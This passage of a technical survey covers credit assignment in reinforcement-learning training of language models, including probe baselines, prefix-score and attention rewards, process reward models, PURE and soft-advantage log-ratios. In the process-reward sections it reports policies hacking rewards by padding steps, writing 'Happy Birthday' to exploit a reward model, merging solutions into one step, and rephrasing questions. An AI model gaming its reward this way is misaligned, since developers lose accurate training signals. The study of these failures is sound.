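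A baseline from a rollout's own features would bias the gradient. The probe learns to predict the reward of another rollout for the same prompt, so it estimates how easy the prompt is. It predicts a higher reward when an answer is going well, because such an answer looks like an answer to an easy prompt. If the policy solves a problem half the time, and the probe predicts 0.6 from a successful rollout and 0.4 from a failed one, the advantages are +0.4 and −0.4 instead of +0.5 and −0.5, and the gradient shrinks by a fifth. Adjusting the learning rate can correct the factor $(G-1)/G$ but not this shrinkage, which varies between prompts and between kinds of answers, so that the policy learns least from the successes that the probe recognizes best.

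POISE therefore samples two independent rollouts per prompt and swaps their predictions:

$$\hat A_1=R_1-g(\phi_2),\qquad \hat A_2=R_2-g(\phi_1)$$

Here $\phi_i$ stands for the features of rollout $i$ and $g$ for the probe. In the example, if the first rollout succeeds and the second fails, the advantages are 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. RLOO would give +1 and −1 for the same two rollouts. If both succeed, RLOO gives both an advantage of zero, while POISE gives each 1 − 0.6 = +0.4, so a prompt can still provide a training signal when its rollouts receive equal rewards.

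The probe must be updated as the policy changes. At every step, POISE computes the baselines with the old probe before refitting it on the new rollouts and a buffer of recent ones. During the first 16 steps, while the buffer fills, POISE uses the other rollout's reward as the baseline, as in RLOO. In the multi-domain experiments, Choi and colleagues fitted separate probes for mathematics, code and everything else. Every 40 steps, they compared predictions with the average reward of eight rollouts per prompt, and they found no loss of accuracy over the run.

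They also compared the probe with a full-size critic, across four policies with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters and five datasets. Both learned from the same 4,096 examples and then predicted the average of eight rewards on new prompts. The probe had the smaller error in 16 of the 20 cases and the higher correlation in 18. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, the probe had a mean absolute error of 0.141 and a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.262 and 0.68 for the critic. The comparison somewhat favored the probe, because the critic received only the prompt while the probe also received an answer, and because 4,096 examples are few for training a whole network. In a separate test on mathematics, a probe that used only the prompt's hidden states reached a correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.83 for the full probe. Much of the probe's advantage thus seems to come from having an answer as input.

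The main training runs used 92,000 automatically checkable prompts from six domains, including mathematics, code, science and logic. POISE, RLOO and DAPO had the same compute budget and the same number of rollouts per update. The next table gives the average scores on 17 benchmarks for these three methods and for PPO with a full-size critic that predicts a value at every token.

| Method (rollouts per prompt) | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
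|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO (2) | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO (8) | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO with critic (1) | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE (2) | 58.10 | 49.92 |

The POISE and RLOO runs differ only in the baseline, so comparing them gives the cleanest estimate of the probe's benefit, about 1.6 points. RLOO with two rollouts roughly matched DAPO with eight, which fits the argument that more prompts can make up for a worse baseline. DAPO still did slightly better than POISE on both mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B. POISE leads PPO by less than one point on both models, which is small enough to be chance. Its firmer advantage over PPO is that it doesn't train a second large network.

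The crossover made a large difference in a smaller set of runs on mathematics alone. Qwen3-4B's average score over seven competitions rose from 25.8% to 50.1% with POISE and to 49.3% with PPO and its critic. A probe given only the prompt, which needed just one rollout, reached 47.5%. A probe that used each rollout's own features reached only 40.7%, even though it also trained on twice as many prompts per update as POISE. In these runs, the bias from using a rollout's own features hurt more than the lower accuracy of the prompt-only probe.

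Choi and colleagues tested POISE only with automatically checked rewards and left noisier scores from rubrics or model judges to future work. The probe predicts one value for the whole prompt, so it replaces the critic as a baseline but does not assign credit to individual tokens.

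## Spreading a reward model's score over the tokens

A baseline for the whole prompt gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a bad opening gets credit when later tokens correct it. A reward model can help separate the good tokens from the bad, because it computes hidden states and attention weights for every token when it scores an answer. Some methods turn these into a reward for each token, and others get token or step rewards from a second model. All of these methods are meant to assign credit within an answer, as a critic would, but some also change which answers training favours.

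### Differences between prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED* (short for reward redistribution), apply the reward model's output layer at every token instead of only at the last one. This gives a score $r(x,y_{\le t})$ for every prefix, and each token earns the change in score that it causes:

$$\tilde r_t=r(x,y_{\le t})-r(x,y_{\le t-1})$$

In RED's example, the reward model gives a score of 0.8 to an answer that begins "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator". The usual method assigns the whole score to the end marker, while RED gives the largest share to "Yes". The reward model has to process the whole answer in either case, so scoring the prefixes takes almost no extra computation.

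In the toy example, C earns 1, D earns 0, and A is the better first token because the policy usually follows it with C. Suppose the reward model scores the empty answer 0.5, A 0.4 and B 0.6, so it wrongly ranks B above A.

| Rollout | Reward of first token | Reward of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| A, D | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| B, C | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| B, D | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

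In each sum, the score after the first token cancels, just as intermediate values cancel in a sum of advantages, so every total is the final score minus 0.5. Because the same 0.5 is subtracted for every policy, the best policy stays the best despite the reward model's mistake.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general theorem, known as potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

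$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Any policy that is optimal with the added reward is then also optimal without it. RED fits this form if $\gamma=1$, the potential is the reward model's score for the prefix, and the potential after the end marker is zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy. In a well-known example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received rewards for moving closer but no penalties for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

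The cancellation that leaves the best policy unchanged also limits what prefix scores can do. If each token's weight is the sum of all rewards from that token on, the second token after A gets $R-0.4$, and the prefix score is only a baseline, like a critic's prediction at $\lambda=1$. B still gets +0.5 in the rollout B, C. Prefix scores start to assign credit only when nearby rewards count for more than distant ones, as in GAE with $\lambda$ below 1, but then their errors can change the expected gradient. If each token's weight is just its own reward, the expected gradient for A is −0.05 instead of +0.15. A critic that makes the same predictions gives the same result at $\lambda=0$.

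Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts its value estimates at the potential. PPO with RED should therefore behave roughly like PPO with a critic that starts from the reward model's prefix scores. Many implementations already initialize the critic from the reward model, so RED adds less to them. Combining RED with this initialization would at first count the prefix scores twice, because under RED the critic only has to predict the reward still to come.

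Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on Nectar, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with those of the supervised model it started from, and judged some of the comparisons to be ties.

| Base model | Method | Reward-model score | GPT-4 wins | GPT-4 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | PPO | 1.46 | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | PPO with RED | 3.48 | 59.5% | 20.5% |
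| Llama 3 8B | PPO | 3.97 | 38.0% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PPO with RED | 5.63 | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO | 4.16 | 28.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PPO with RED | 4.50 | 33.5% | 28.5% |

RED raised the reward-model score every time, but in GPT-4's judgment only LLaMA-7B, the oldest model, clearly improved. For the other two, both wins and losses increased. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4's verdicts became more favorable for LLaMA-7B and Qwen2.5-7B but slightly less favorable for Llama 3.

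RED's gains were smaller with RLOO (from 0.202 to 0.205 on the summaries), and there is a reason to expect little effect. If RLOO sums the token rewards over the whole answer, the prompt's score cancels in the comparison with the other rollouts, so RED changes nothing. RED can make a difference only if each token's weight excludes the rewards that came before it.

Li and colleagues also added random noise to the token rewards and subtracted the total noise from the last token's reward, and RED still beat ordinary PPO. But the noise did not depend on which token the policy chose, so it could make the gradient noisier but not bias it. The test does not show what happens when a reward model consistently overrates a certain kind of opening.

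### Why prefix scores may be wrong

Such consistent errors are likely, because reward models normally learn from pairs of finished answers. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the scores of the two full answers. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a model trained this way may assign arbitrary scores to partial answers. For example, the model may give a half-written sentence the low score it would give a finished answer that breaks off there. The token that completes the sentence then earns a large reward just for finishing it.

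One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes too. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) adds a loss term that pushes a prefix's score toward that of its best possible completion. This suits a decoder that searches for the best answer, but credit assignment needs a different value. In the toy example, the best completion earns 1 after either A or B, so the two tokens would get the same score even though the policy succeeds four times as often after A. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) instead trains the model to score partial and complete answers consistently, while keeping the scores of partial answers in line with human preferences.

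These three papers study decoding, where prefix scores are used directly to choose the next token, so an error immediately changes the output. Errors do less harm in training as long as the rewards telescope. But even the PPO critics that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined, which are trained on prefixes, ranked next steps no better than chance for most of training. There is therefore little reason to trust prefix scores for credit assignment when they come from a reward model that wasn't trained on prefixes.

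### Dividing the score by attention weights

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's attention weights instead of prefix scores. When the reward model computes its score at the last token, these weights determine how much information it draws from each earlier token. The method averages them over the attention heads of the last layer and rescales them to sum to 1 over the answer. Token $t$ then gets the reward $\alpha_t\,r(x,y)$, where $\alpha_t$ is its rescaled weight. This also adds almost no computation, but as with RED, the policy and the reward model must split text into the same tokens.

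Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, with the final score times the attention accumulated so far as the potential. But a potential may depend only on the current state, and both the final score and the attention weights depend on tokens that the policy has not yet written, so the shaping theorem does not apply. The token rewards still add up to the final score, so the total for each answer is unchanged. However, the usual practice of leaving out earlier rewards when weighting a later token's gradient is valid only if the later token cannot affect those rewards, and here it can.

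Suppose D earned 0.8 in the toy example instead of 0, and the reward model put 20% of its attention on C when C came second, but 50% on D. From the second token on, C would bring a reward of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and D would bring 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Training would favour D, the worse token, because the rest of C's reward would go to the first token, where it wouldn't reinforce the choice of C.

Attention weights are also never negative, so all tokens in an answer get rewards of the same sign. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes good and bad passages in the same answer look alike.

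Their experiments compared attention weights with the usual single reward and with a uniform split across all tokens. The table shows the average reward during PPO training.

| Task | Single final reward | Uniform split | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6B) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7B) | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

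In the dialogue task, the uniform split achieved 86% of the improvement without any information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, PPO with a single reward often became unstable, while all the methods with token rewards, including the uniform split, stayed stable. This is probably because at $\lambda<1$ the final reward barely reaches the early tokens of a long answer, and any split places some of the reward closer to them. If so, raising $\lambda$ might have much the same effect.

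Li and colleagues included attention weighting in their comparison with RED. On Nectar, attention weighting scored −0.43 with LLaMA-7B, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO, and it also scored below PPO with Llama 3. They suggest that attention does not reflect how much each token contributed to the score. Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, but the two sets of results together give little support for attention as a measure of credit.

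### Good and bad spans marked by a language model

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, use a general-purpose language model to identify good and bad spans in the policy's output. The prompt contains a description of the task, three worked examples, the output and, optionally, its score. This "critic" is not a value network, since it doesn't predict future reward. Each token in an identified span gets +1 if the span is good and −1 if it is bad. In a film review containing the phrases "breathtaking visuals" and "story falls flat", the two tokens of the first phrase get +1 and the three tokens of the second get −1. The method multiplies these marks by a small coefficient, 0.2 in this task, and adds them to the ordinary score, which is −2 in this example and goes on the last token.

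In an experiment on reducing toxic text, GPT-2 Large was the policy, GPT-3.5 marked the spans, and an automatic toxicity classifier supplied the score. The policy wrote 25 continuations for each prompt. At least one was toxic for 2.6% of prompts with ordinary PPO and for 0.8% with span marks. When a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model both wrote the continuations and marked the spans, the rate fell from 12.5% to 3.7%. The gain remained when Cao and colleagues compared the Llama 2 runs at equal computation, including the computation used for marking. They also compared span marks with prefix scores, which come from running the toxicity classifier on partial sentences. The average toxicity of the worst continuation was 0.050 with span marks and 0.081 with prefix scores.

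The marks do not cancel, so they change the objective. With a coefficient of 0.2, an answer gains 0.6 in reward for three more tokens marked as good, even if its score stays the same, and a policy could learn to pad its answers with phrases that earn such marks. This need not be harmful if the critic marks tokens well. In the toxicity task, training on GPT-3.5's marks alone worked better than training on the classifier's score alone, even though Cao and colleagues measured success with that same classifier.

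This also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from credit assignment. When Cao and colleagues marked random tokens as a control, the benefit disappeared. But random marks also carry no information about how good the answer is as a whole. Shuffling the real marks within each answer would be a cleaner test, because it would keep that information and remove only the marks' locations.

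### Process reward models and the trouble with sums

A process reward model is trained to score the steps in an answer, typically the lines of a mathematical solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes models that output a number for each step and others that write a critique first. People may label the steps for training, as in the PRM800K dataset, or the labels may be generated automatically, for example by completing the solution many times from each step and counting the successes. Some methods need no step labels and compute the scores from log-ratios.

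Process reward models are good at picking the best of many finished solutions, but *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls their record mixed, and the *DeepSeek-R1* report listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. One cause is that most of them score whether each step is correct, and these scores do not telescope, so the total grows with the number of correct steps. If every correct step earns 0.9, a three-step solution earns 2.7, and adding ten true but useless steps raises that to 11.7. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that policies learn to repeat unnecessary steps to collect more reward. It proposes two fixes. "Clip" sets the reward of most steps to zero and leaves only penalties for low-scoring ones. "Delta" uses differences between the scores of adjacent steps, so that the scores in between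 cancel and extra steps cannot raise the total without limit.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a second problem with summing rewards. In one of their training rollouts, three planning steps came before six steps of a flawed solution. Correct-sounding plans scored well, so the summed rewards gave the planning steps weights of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and gave every solution step a negative weight. A policy that learns from many such rollouts plans at length and stops before solving anything.

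Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. An answer is worth as much as its worst step, which is also how researchers often use process reward models to choose among finished solutions. Each step up to the worst one gets the worst score as its weight, and later steps get zero. To implement this without rewriting the training code, PURE transforms the step scores before the usual summation:

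$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i$$

For step scores of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8, the ordinary sums from each step onward are 1.2, 0.3 and 0.8, so the faulty second step gets a positive weight. At $T=0.1$, the value used in training, PURE's transformed scores are nearly 0, −0.5 and 0, so the weights become about −0.5, −0.5 and 0. PURE's totals stay within the range of a single step's score, however long the answer is.

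Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The next table gives the averages at each run's best checkpoint when the minimum score is used instead of the sum.

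| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Automatic check only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Process scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Process scores, plus the check on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training with process scores also reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the steps needed with the automatic check. The figure of 53.3 overstates the improvement, because most of the lead comes from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems. Without AMC23, the combined reward beats the automatic check by 0.6 points on that model, though still by more than 3 points on the other two.

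Using the minimum only delayed exploitation of the process reward model. In the run trained on process scores alone, accuracy dropped sharply at step 270 while the process scores kept rising. The policy had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. A process reward model reads from left to right, so it gave these harmless openings high scores with no information about whether a solution would follow. Adding the automatic check on a tenth of the problems stopped this.

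The baseline caused another failure. Cheng and colleagues first subtracted the average step score of the other rollouts from each step's score. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step answer loses 1.0 in total and a one-step answer loses only 0.1. The policy therefore learned to write its whole solution as a single very long step. They solved this with a per-token baseline that does not depend on the number of steps.

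Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, reran PURE with two process reward models of their own. The first learned from the human labels in PRM800K. With it, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations despite the minimum. The second learned, without labels, to locate the first error in a solution from the probabilities that a language model gave to "+" and "−" after each step. With it, both mathematics policies finished training on process scores alone without any sign of exploitation. The smaller one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% when trained with the automatic check. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B eventually exploited both process reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues do not fully know why the unsupervised model is more robust. Their results show that taking the minimum does not guarantee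 stable training, and that PURE's stability depends heavily on the reward model.

### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should measure how much it changes the chance of success, whether or not the step is correct. They measure this change under a prover, a separate policy that tries to finish the problem from the points before and after the step. The weight of a step $a$ in state $s$ is

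$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the policy's own chance of success after the step, and $A^\mu$ is the change in the prover's chance.

If the prover is the policy itself, the second term is the policy's own advantage, which adds no information and leaves the direction of the expected gradient unchanged. A prover that can solve the problem from any step, or one that always fails, is no more useful, because no step changes its chance of success. Setlur and colleagues recommend a best-of-$K$ prover, which makes $K$ attempts with the original policy and succeeds if any of them does. If the policy succeeds with probability $q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. The table shows how well it separates two steps.

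| Policy's chance after each step | Gap at $K=1$ | Gap at $K=4$ | Gap at $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.53 |

More attempts widen the difference on hard problems and remove it on easy ones. When Setlur and colleagues searched for solutions with a fixed policy, $K=4$ worked best.

Progress is the change in the prover's chance of success, so it is a difference of potentials. If each step's weight also included all later progress, the intermediate terms would cancel and the prover would supply only a baseline. Because the formula counts only the current step's progress, the prover can influence the average gradient, and the shaping theorem no longer guarantees that the best policy stays the same. Suppose a prover in the toy example succeeded 40% of the time after A and 90% after B. With $\alpha=2$, the gradient for A would go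 from +0.15 to −0.10. The analysis by Setlur and colleagues therefore requires a prover that separates the policy's steps well but does not rank them too differently from the policy's own advantages.

Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict progress and used it to train Gemma 2 policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The policies were more than 7% more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone, and they reached the same accuracy about six times faster. For both sizes, the best prover was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which the policies overtook within a few updates. When they instead rewarded the chance of success, measured with a strong prover, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover is still likely to succeed after each rephrasing, so every rephrasing earned a high reward even though it made no progress.

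The sixfold saving does not count the computation needed to make the labels, which requires many completions from points inside each solution. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) finds that including it can reverse a comparison, since a step-level reward that performs better per update may perform worse per generated token. The paper considers an alternative that takes less computation: predicting each prompt's success rate with one forward pass and training on prompts with rates near one half, where groups with equal rewards are rarest. The objection does not apply to RED or attention weights, which generate no extra text.

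### Tasks without an automatic check

PURE remained stable only with correct answers for a tenth of its problems, and Cheng and colleagues noticed the exploitation only because they could see accuracy fall while the process scores rose. Neither correct answers nor accuracy measurements are available for essays, advice and summaries. One response is to make such tasks easier to check. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) derives rewards from reference answers, and points out that earlier work with trained verifiers had mostly used answers of about ten words.

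*Grad2Reward* (2026) uses a language model to judge the whole answer and extracts token rewards from that model. It computes the gradient of the judge's verdict with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the judge. The inner product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how much the token affected the verdict, and the method converts these estimates into rewards. Unlike an attention weight, an inner product can be negative, so it can separate good passages from bad ones in the same answer. But like attention weights, the gradient depends on the finished answer, so later tokens can change the reward of earlier ones.

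For open-ended tasks, differences between prefix scores have the clearest theoretical advantage because they give the policy no new way to raise its total by padding. However, they don't protect against flaws in the final score. Chan and colleagues warn that a method that is better at optimizing a reward model may also be better at exploiting it. The Nectar results for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are consistent with this, since reward-model scores rose but GPT-4's preference barely changed. Anyone who trains this way needs a second judge, one that plays no part in the reward, to compare methods.

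## Deriving an advantage from the policy's own probabilities

For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, $\beta$ times a token's log-ratio equals its advantage, provided the advantage counts future penalties as well as rewards. With this policy, one could assign credit to every token without a critic, a reward model or extra rollouts. Real policies only approximate it, so their log-ratios may be inaccurate estimates of the advantage.

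### Soft values and the log-ratio identity

The soft value $V^*(s)$ is the highest reward, net of KL penalties, that any policy can expect from state $s$ onward. Token $a$ brings a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to the next state $s'$, so before its own penalty it is worth

$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+V^*(s')$$

The best policy at $s$ maximizes the average of this quantity minus the penalty:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\Big]$$

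To find the maximum, multiply each reference probability by $e^{Q^*/\beta}$ and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s)=\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

Solving the first equation for $Q^*$ and substituting the result into the objective turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(s)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. A KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, and the soft value is what remains:

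$$V^*(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, with the reference probabilities as weights. Taking the logarithm of $\pi^*$ now gives the identity:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side is the soft advantage.

In the toy example, we use the original probabilities as the reference policy and set $\beta=1$. We compute the soft values backwards from the end of the answer. The soft value is $\log(0.8e+0.2)=0.865$ after A and $\log(0.2e+0.8)=0.295$ after B, which gives $\log(0.5e^{0.865}+0.5e^{0.295})=0.620$ at the prompt.

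| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.639 | +0.245 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.361 | −0.325 |
| C after A | 0.8 | 0.916 | +0.135 |
| D after A | 0.2 | 0.084 | −0.865 |
| C after B | 0.2 | 0.405 | +0.705 |
| D after B | 0.8 | 0.595 | −0.295 |

The log-ratio of A is the soft value after A minus the soft value before it, 0.865 − 0.620 = 0.245. The log-ratios in the rollout A, C add up to 0.380, which is the reward of 1 minus the starting soft value of 0.620. The log-ratios in the rollout B, C have the same total, but B's is −0.325 and C's is +0.705, so C made up for a bad first step.

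These advantages belong to the optimal policy, which can differ a lot from the policy that training started with. How much it differs depends on $\beta$.

| $\beta$ | Soft value after A | Soft value after B | Soft advantage of A | Optimal probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.808 | 0.208 | +0.295 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.865 | 0.295 | +0.245 | 0.639 |
| 0.05 | 0.989 | 0.920 | +0.024 | 0.800 |

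With a large $\beta$, the policy barely changes, and A keeps almost all of the 0.3 advantage it had under the original policy. At $\beta = 0.05$, a typical value for language models, the optimal policy writes C almost every time, even after B, so the first token hardly matters. A low soft advantage can therefore mean that a well-trained policy would recover from the choice, even if the current one usually doesn't.

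### From maximum-entropy reinforcement learning to DPO

The identity is older than its use in language models. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the policy earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Apart from a constant per step, this is the same as a KL penalty toward a reference policy that gives every action equal probability. Earlier researchers had already connected soft values with optimal policies in this setting. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, added that the relation holds along any sequence of actions, whoever chose them. With bonus strength $\tau$ and no discounting,

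$$V^*(s_1)-V^*(s_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big[r(s_i,a_i)-\tau\log\pi^*(a_i\mid s_i)\big]$$

They also proved the converse, that a policy and a value function are both optimal if they satisfy the one-step relation for every state and action. Their algorithm, path consistency learning, therefore minimizes the squared difference between the two sides of the relation. It can learn from old rollouts as well as new ones, whereas an ordinary critic must be updated as the policy changes. In one version, a single network outputs $Q$ for every action. A softmax of these numbers gives the policy, and the logarithm of their summed exponentials gives the value, so no separate critic is needed.

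*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, applied the same algebra to a language model but treated the whole answer as one action. The reward of an answer is then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry comparison of two answers. Developers can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, using $\beta$ times its log-ratio in place of a reward model's score. Training raises the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred answer wins. If $\beta=0.1$ and the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers are +2 and −1, the score difference is 0.3 and that probability is 57%.

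In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) returned the derivation to the level of single tokens. They showed that a language model's logits are always the optimal $Q$-function for *some* reward, and that DPO searches for a reward that fits the preferences. Their $Q^*$ includes $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which the definition above leaves out, so their $Q^*-V^*$ is $\beta\log\pi^*$ rather than $\beta$ times the log-ratio. For A in the toy example, this gives −0.448 instead of +0.245.

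Rafailov and colleagues' evidence for credit assignment is suggestive but thin. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They then inserted two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, a salary of 250k instead of 38k and a "management" position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios identified the erroneous tokens and changed little elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. They gave only a few such examples and called for a larger study.

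They also tested a prediction about search. If the log-ratios contain the soft advantages, searching for the most probable answer under the trained policy should also find the one with the most reward after penalties. Keeping the five most probable partial answers at each step raised the win rate against human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, apparently because the search exploited a flawed reward.

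### Centring the signal

An ordinary advantage averages to zero over the policy's choices, but a soft advantage averages to $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. At the prompt in the toy example, this average is 0.639 × 0.245 − 0.361 × 0.325 = 0.039. The soft value is lower than the average $Q^*$ by this amount because it includes the penalty for the current choice. Subtracting 0.039 from each soft advantage gives +0.206 for token A and −0.364 for token B, which measure how much better or worse each token is than the policy's average choice. The calculation requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just the sampled token.

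If each token's weight is its own soft advantage, skipping the subtraction does not bias the gradient, because the missing term depends only on the state. This no longer holds when the weight also includes later tokens, as in GAE, because the uncentred log-ratios then add up to the reward minus a constant, which omits the penalties that later tokens will incur. In the toy example, the expected gap between A and B shrinks from 0.569 to 0.511, since the policy departs further from the reference after B than after A.

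The average log-ratio also depends on which policy chose the answers. Over the reference policy's choices at the prompt, it is −0.040. Rafailov and colleagues used this to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred answers less likely. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on those same answers, so the average log-ratio on them has to fall below zero as the trained policy moves away from the reference. A falling log-ratio on preferred answers therefore doesn't prove that training has failed.

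Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) start from a slightly different optimum in *VIMPO*, a training algorithm without a critic. Their policy takes the current token's KL penalty into account, but their value is the expected reward alone, without future penalties. They chose this definition to control separately how the penalty enters the value and the policy update, and to avoid estimating future KL terms. In the toy example, the value then equals the probability of writing C, which is 0.916 after A and 0.405 after B. A's probability becomes 0.625, compared with 0.639 at the soft optimum, because the value leaves out the larger penalty that follows B.

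The policy with 0.625 reaches an only slightly lower net reward here, 0.6197 instead of 0.6201, but the centred log-ratio exactly equals the ordinary advantage at this optimum. For A, the log-ratio of 0.223 minus a divergence of 0.032 is 0.192 (from unrounded numbers), the same as the value after A minus the value of 0.724 at the prompt. The two definitions could differ more in long answers if some openings lead to much larger penalties than others.

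### What one can recover from log-ratios

Even exact log-ratios do not determine the reward of each token. In the toy example, A and C have true rewards of 0 and 1 but log-ratios of 0.245 and 0.135. The rewards and log-ratios differ by a potential-based shaping term whose potential is the soft value, so training on either leads to the same optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that the two also predict the same preferences between answers to one prompt.

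The total for an answer is its reward minus the soft value of the prompt. Totals can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but they can't be used to compare rewards across prompts. A summary that earns 4 on an easy post can have a lower total than one that earns 2 on a hard post. With pass/fail rewards, successes would have positive totals and failures negative ones, but some totals would be close to zero. On a problem with a soft value of 0.95, a success would total only +0.05, and a small error in the log-ratios could turn it negative.

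Agents that use tools or talk to users add another difficulty, because the next state no longer follows from the token alone. Suppose an agent can make tool call X, which succeeds 80% of the time, or Y, which succeeds 20% of the time. The reference policy picks each half the time, success gives a reward of 1, and the agent makes no other choices. The two calls are worth their expected rewards, 0.8 and 0.2, because the policy cannot influence the tool's response. At $\beta=1$, the soft value at the start is $\log(0.5e^{0.8}+0.5e^{0.2})=0.544$, and the log-ratios are +0.256 for X and −0.344 for Y.

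The log-ratio of X is the same whether the call succeeds or fails. It measures the quality of the choice, not its chance outcome, so it gives the advantage but not the reward. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in general in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. When the environment's responses are random, the soft values in the middle of a rollout no longer cancel, and the summed log-ratios differ from the total reward by terms that the two policies' probabilities do not determine. The soft advantage still equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, because $Q^*$ already averages over the responses. Nachum and colleagues' theorems had also covered random environments. Oh and colleagues newly applied the result to agents that had already been trained, and they call the log-ratio *progress advantage*.

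They describe it as how much better an action is than the average action. Strictly, this is true only after subtracting the KL divergence, which their formula omits.

### How far real policies meet the conditions

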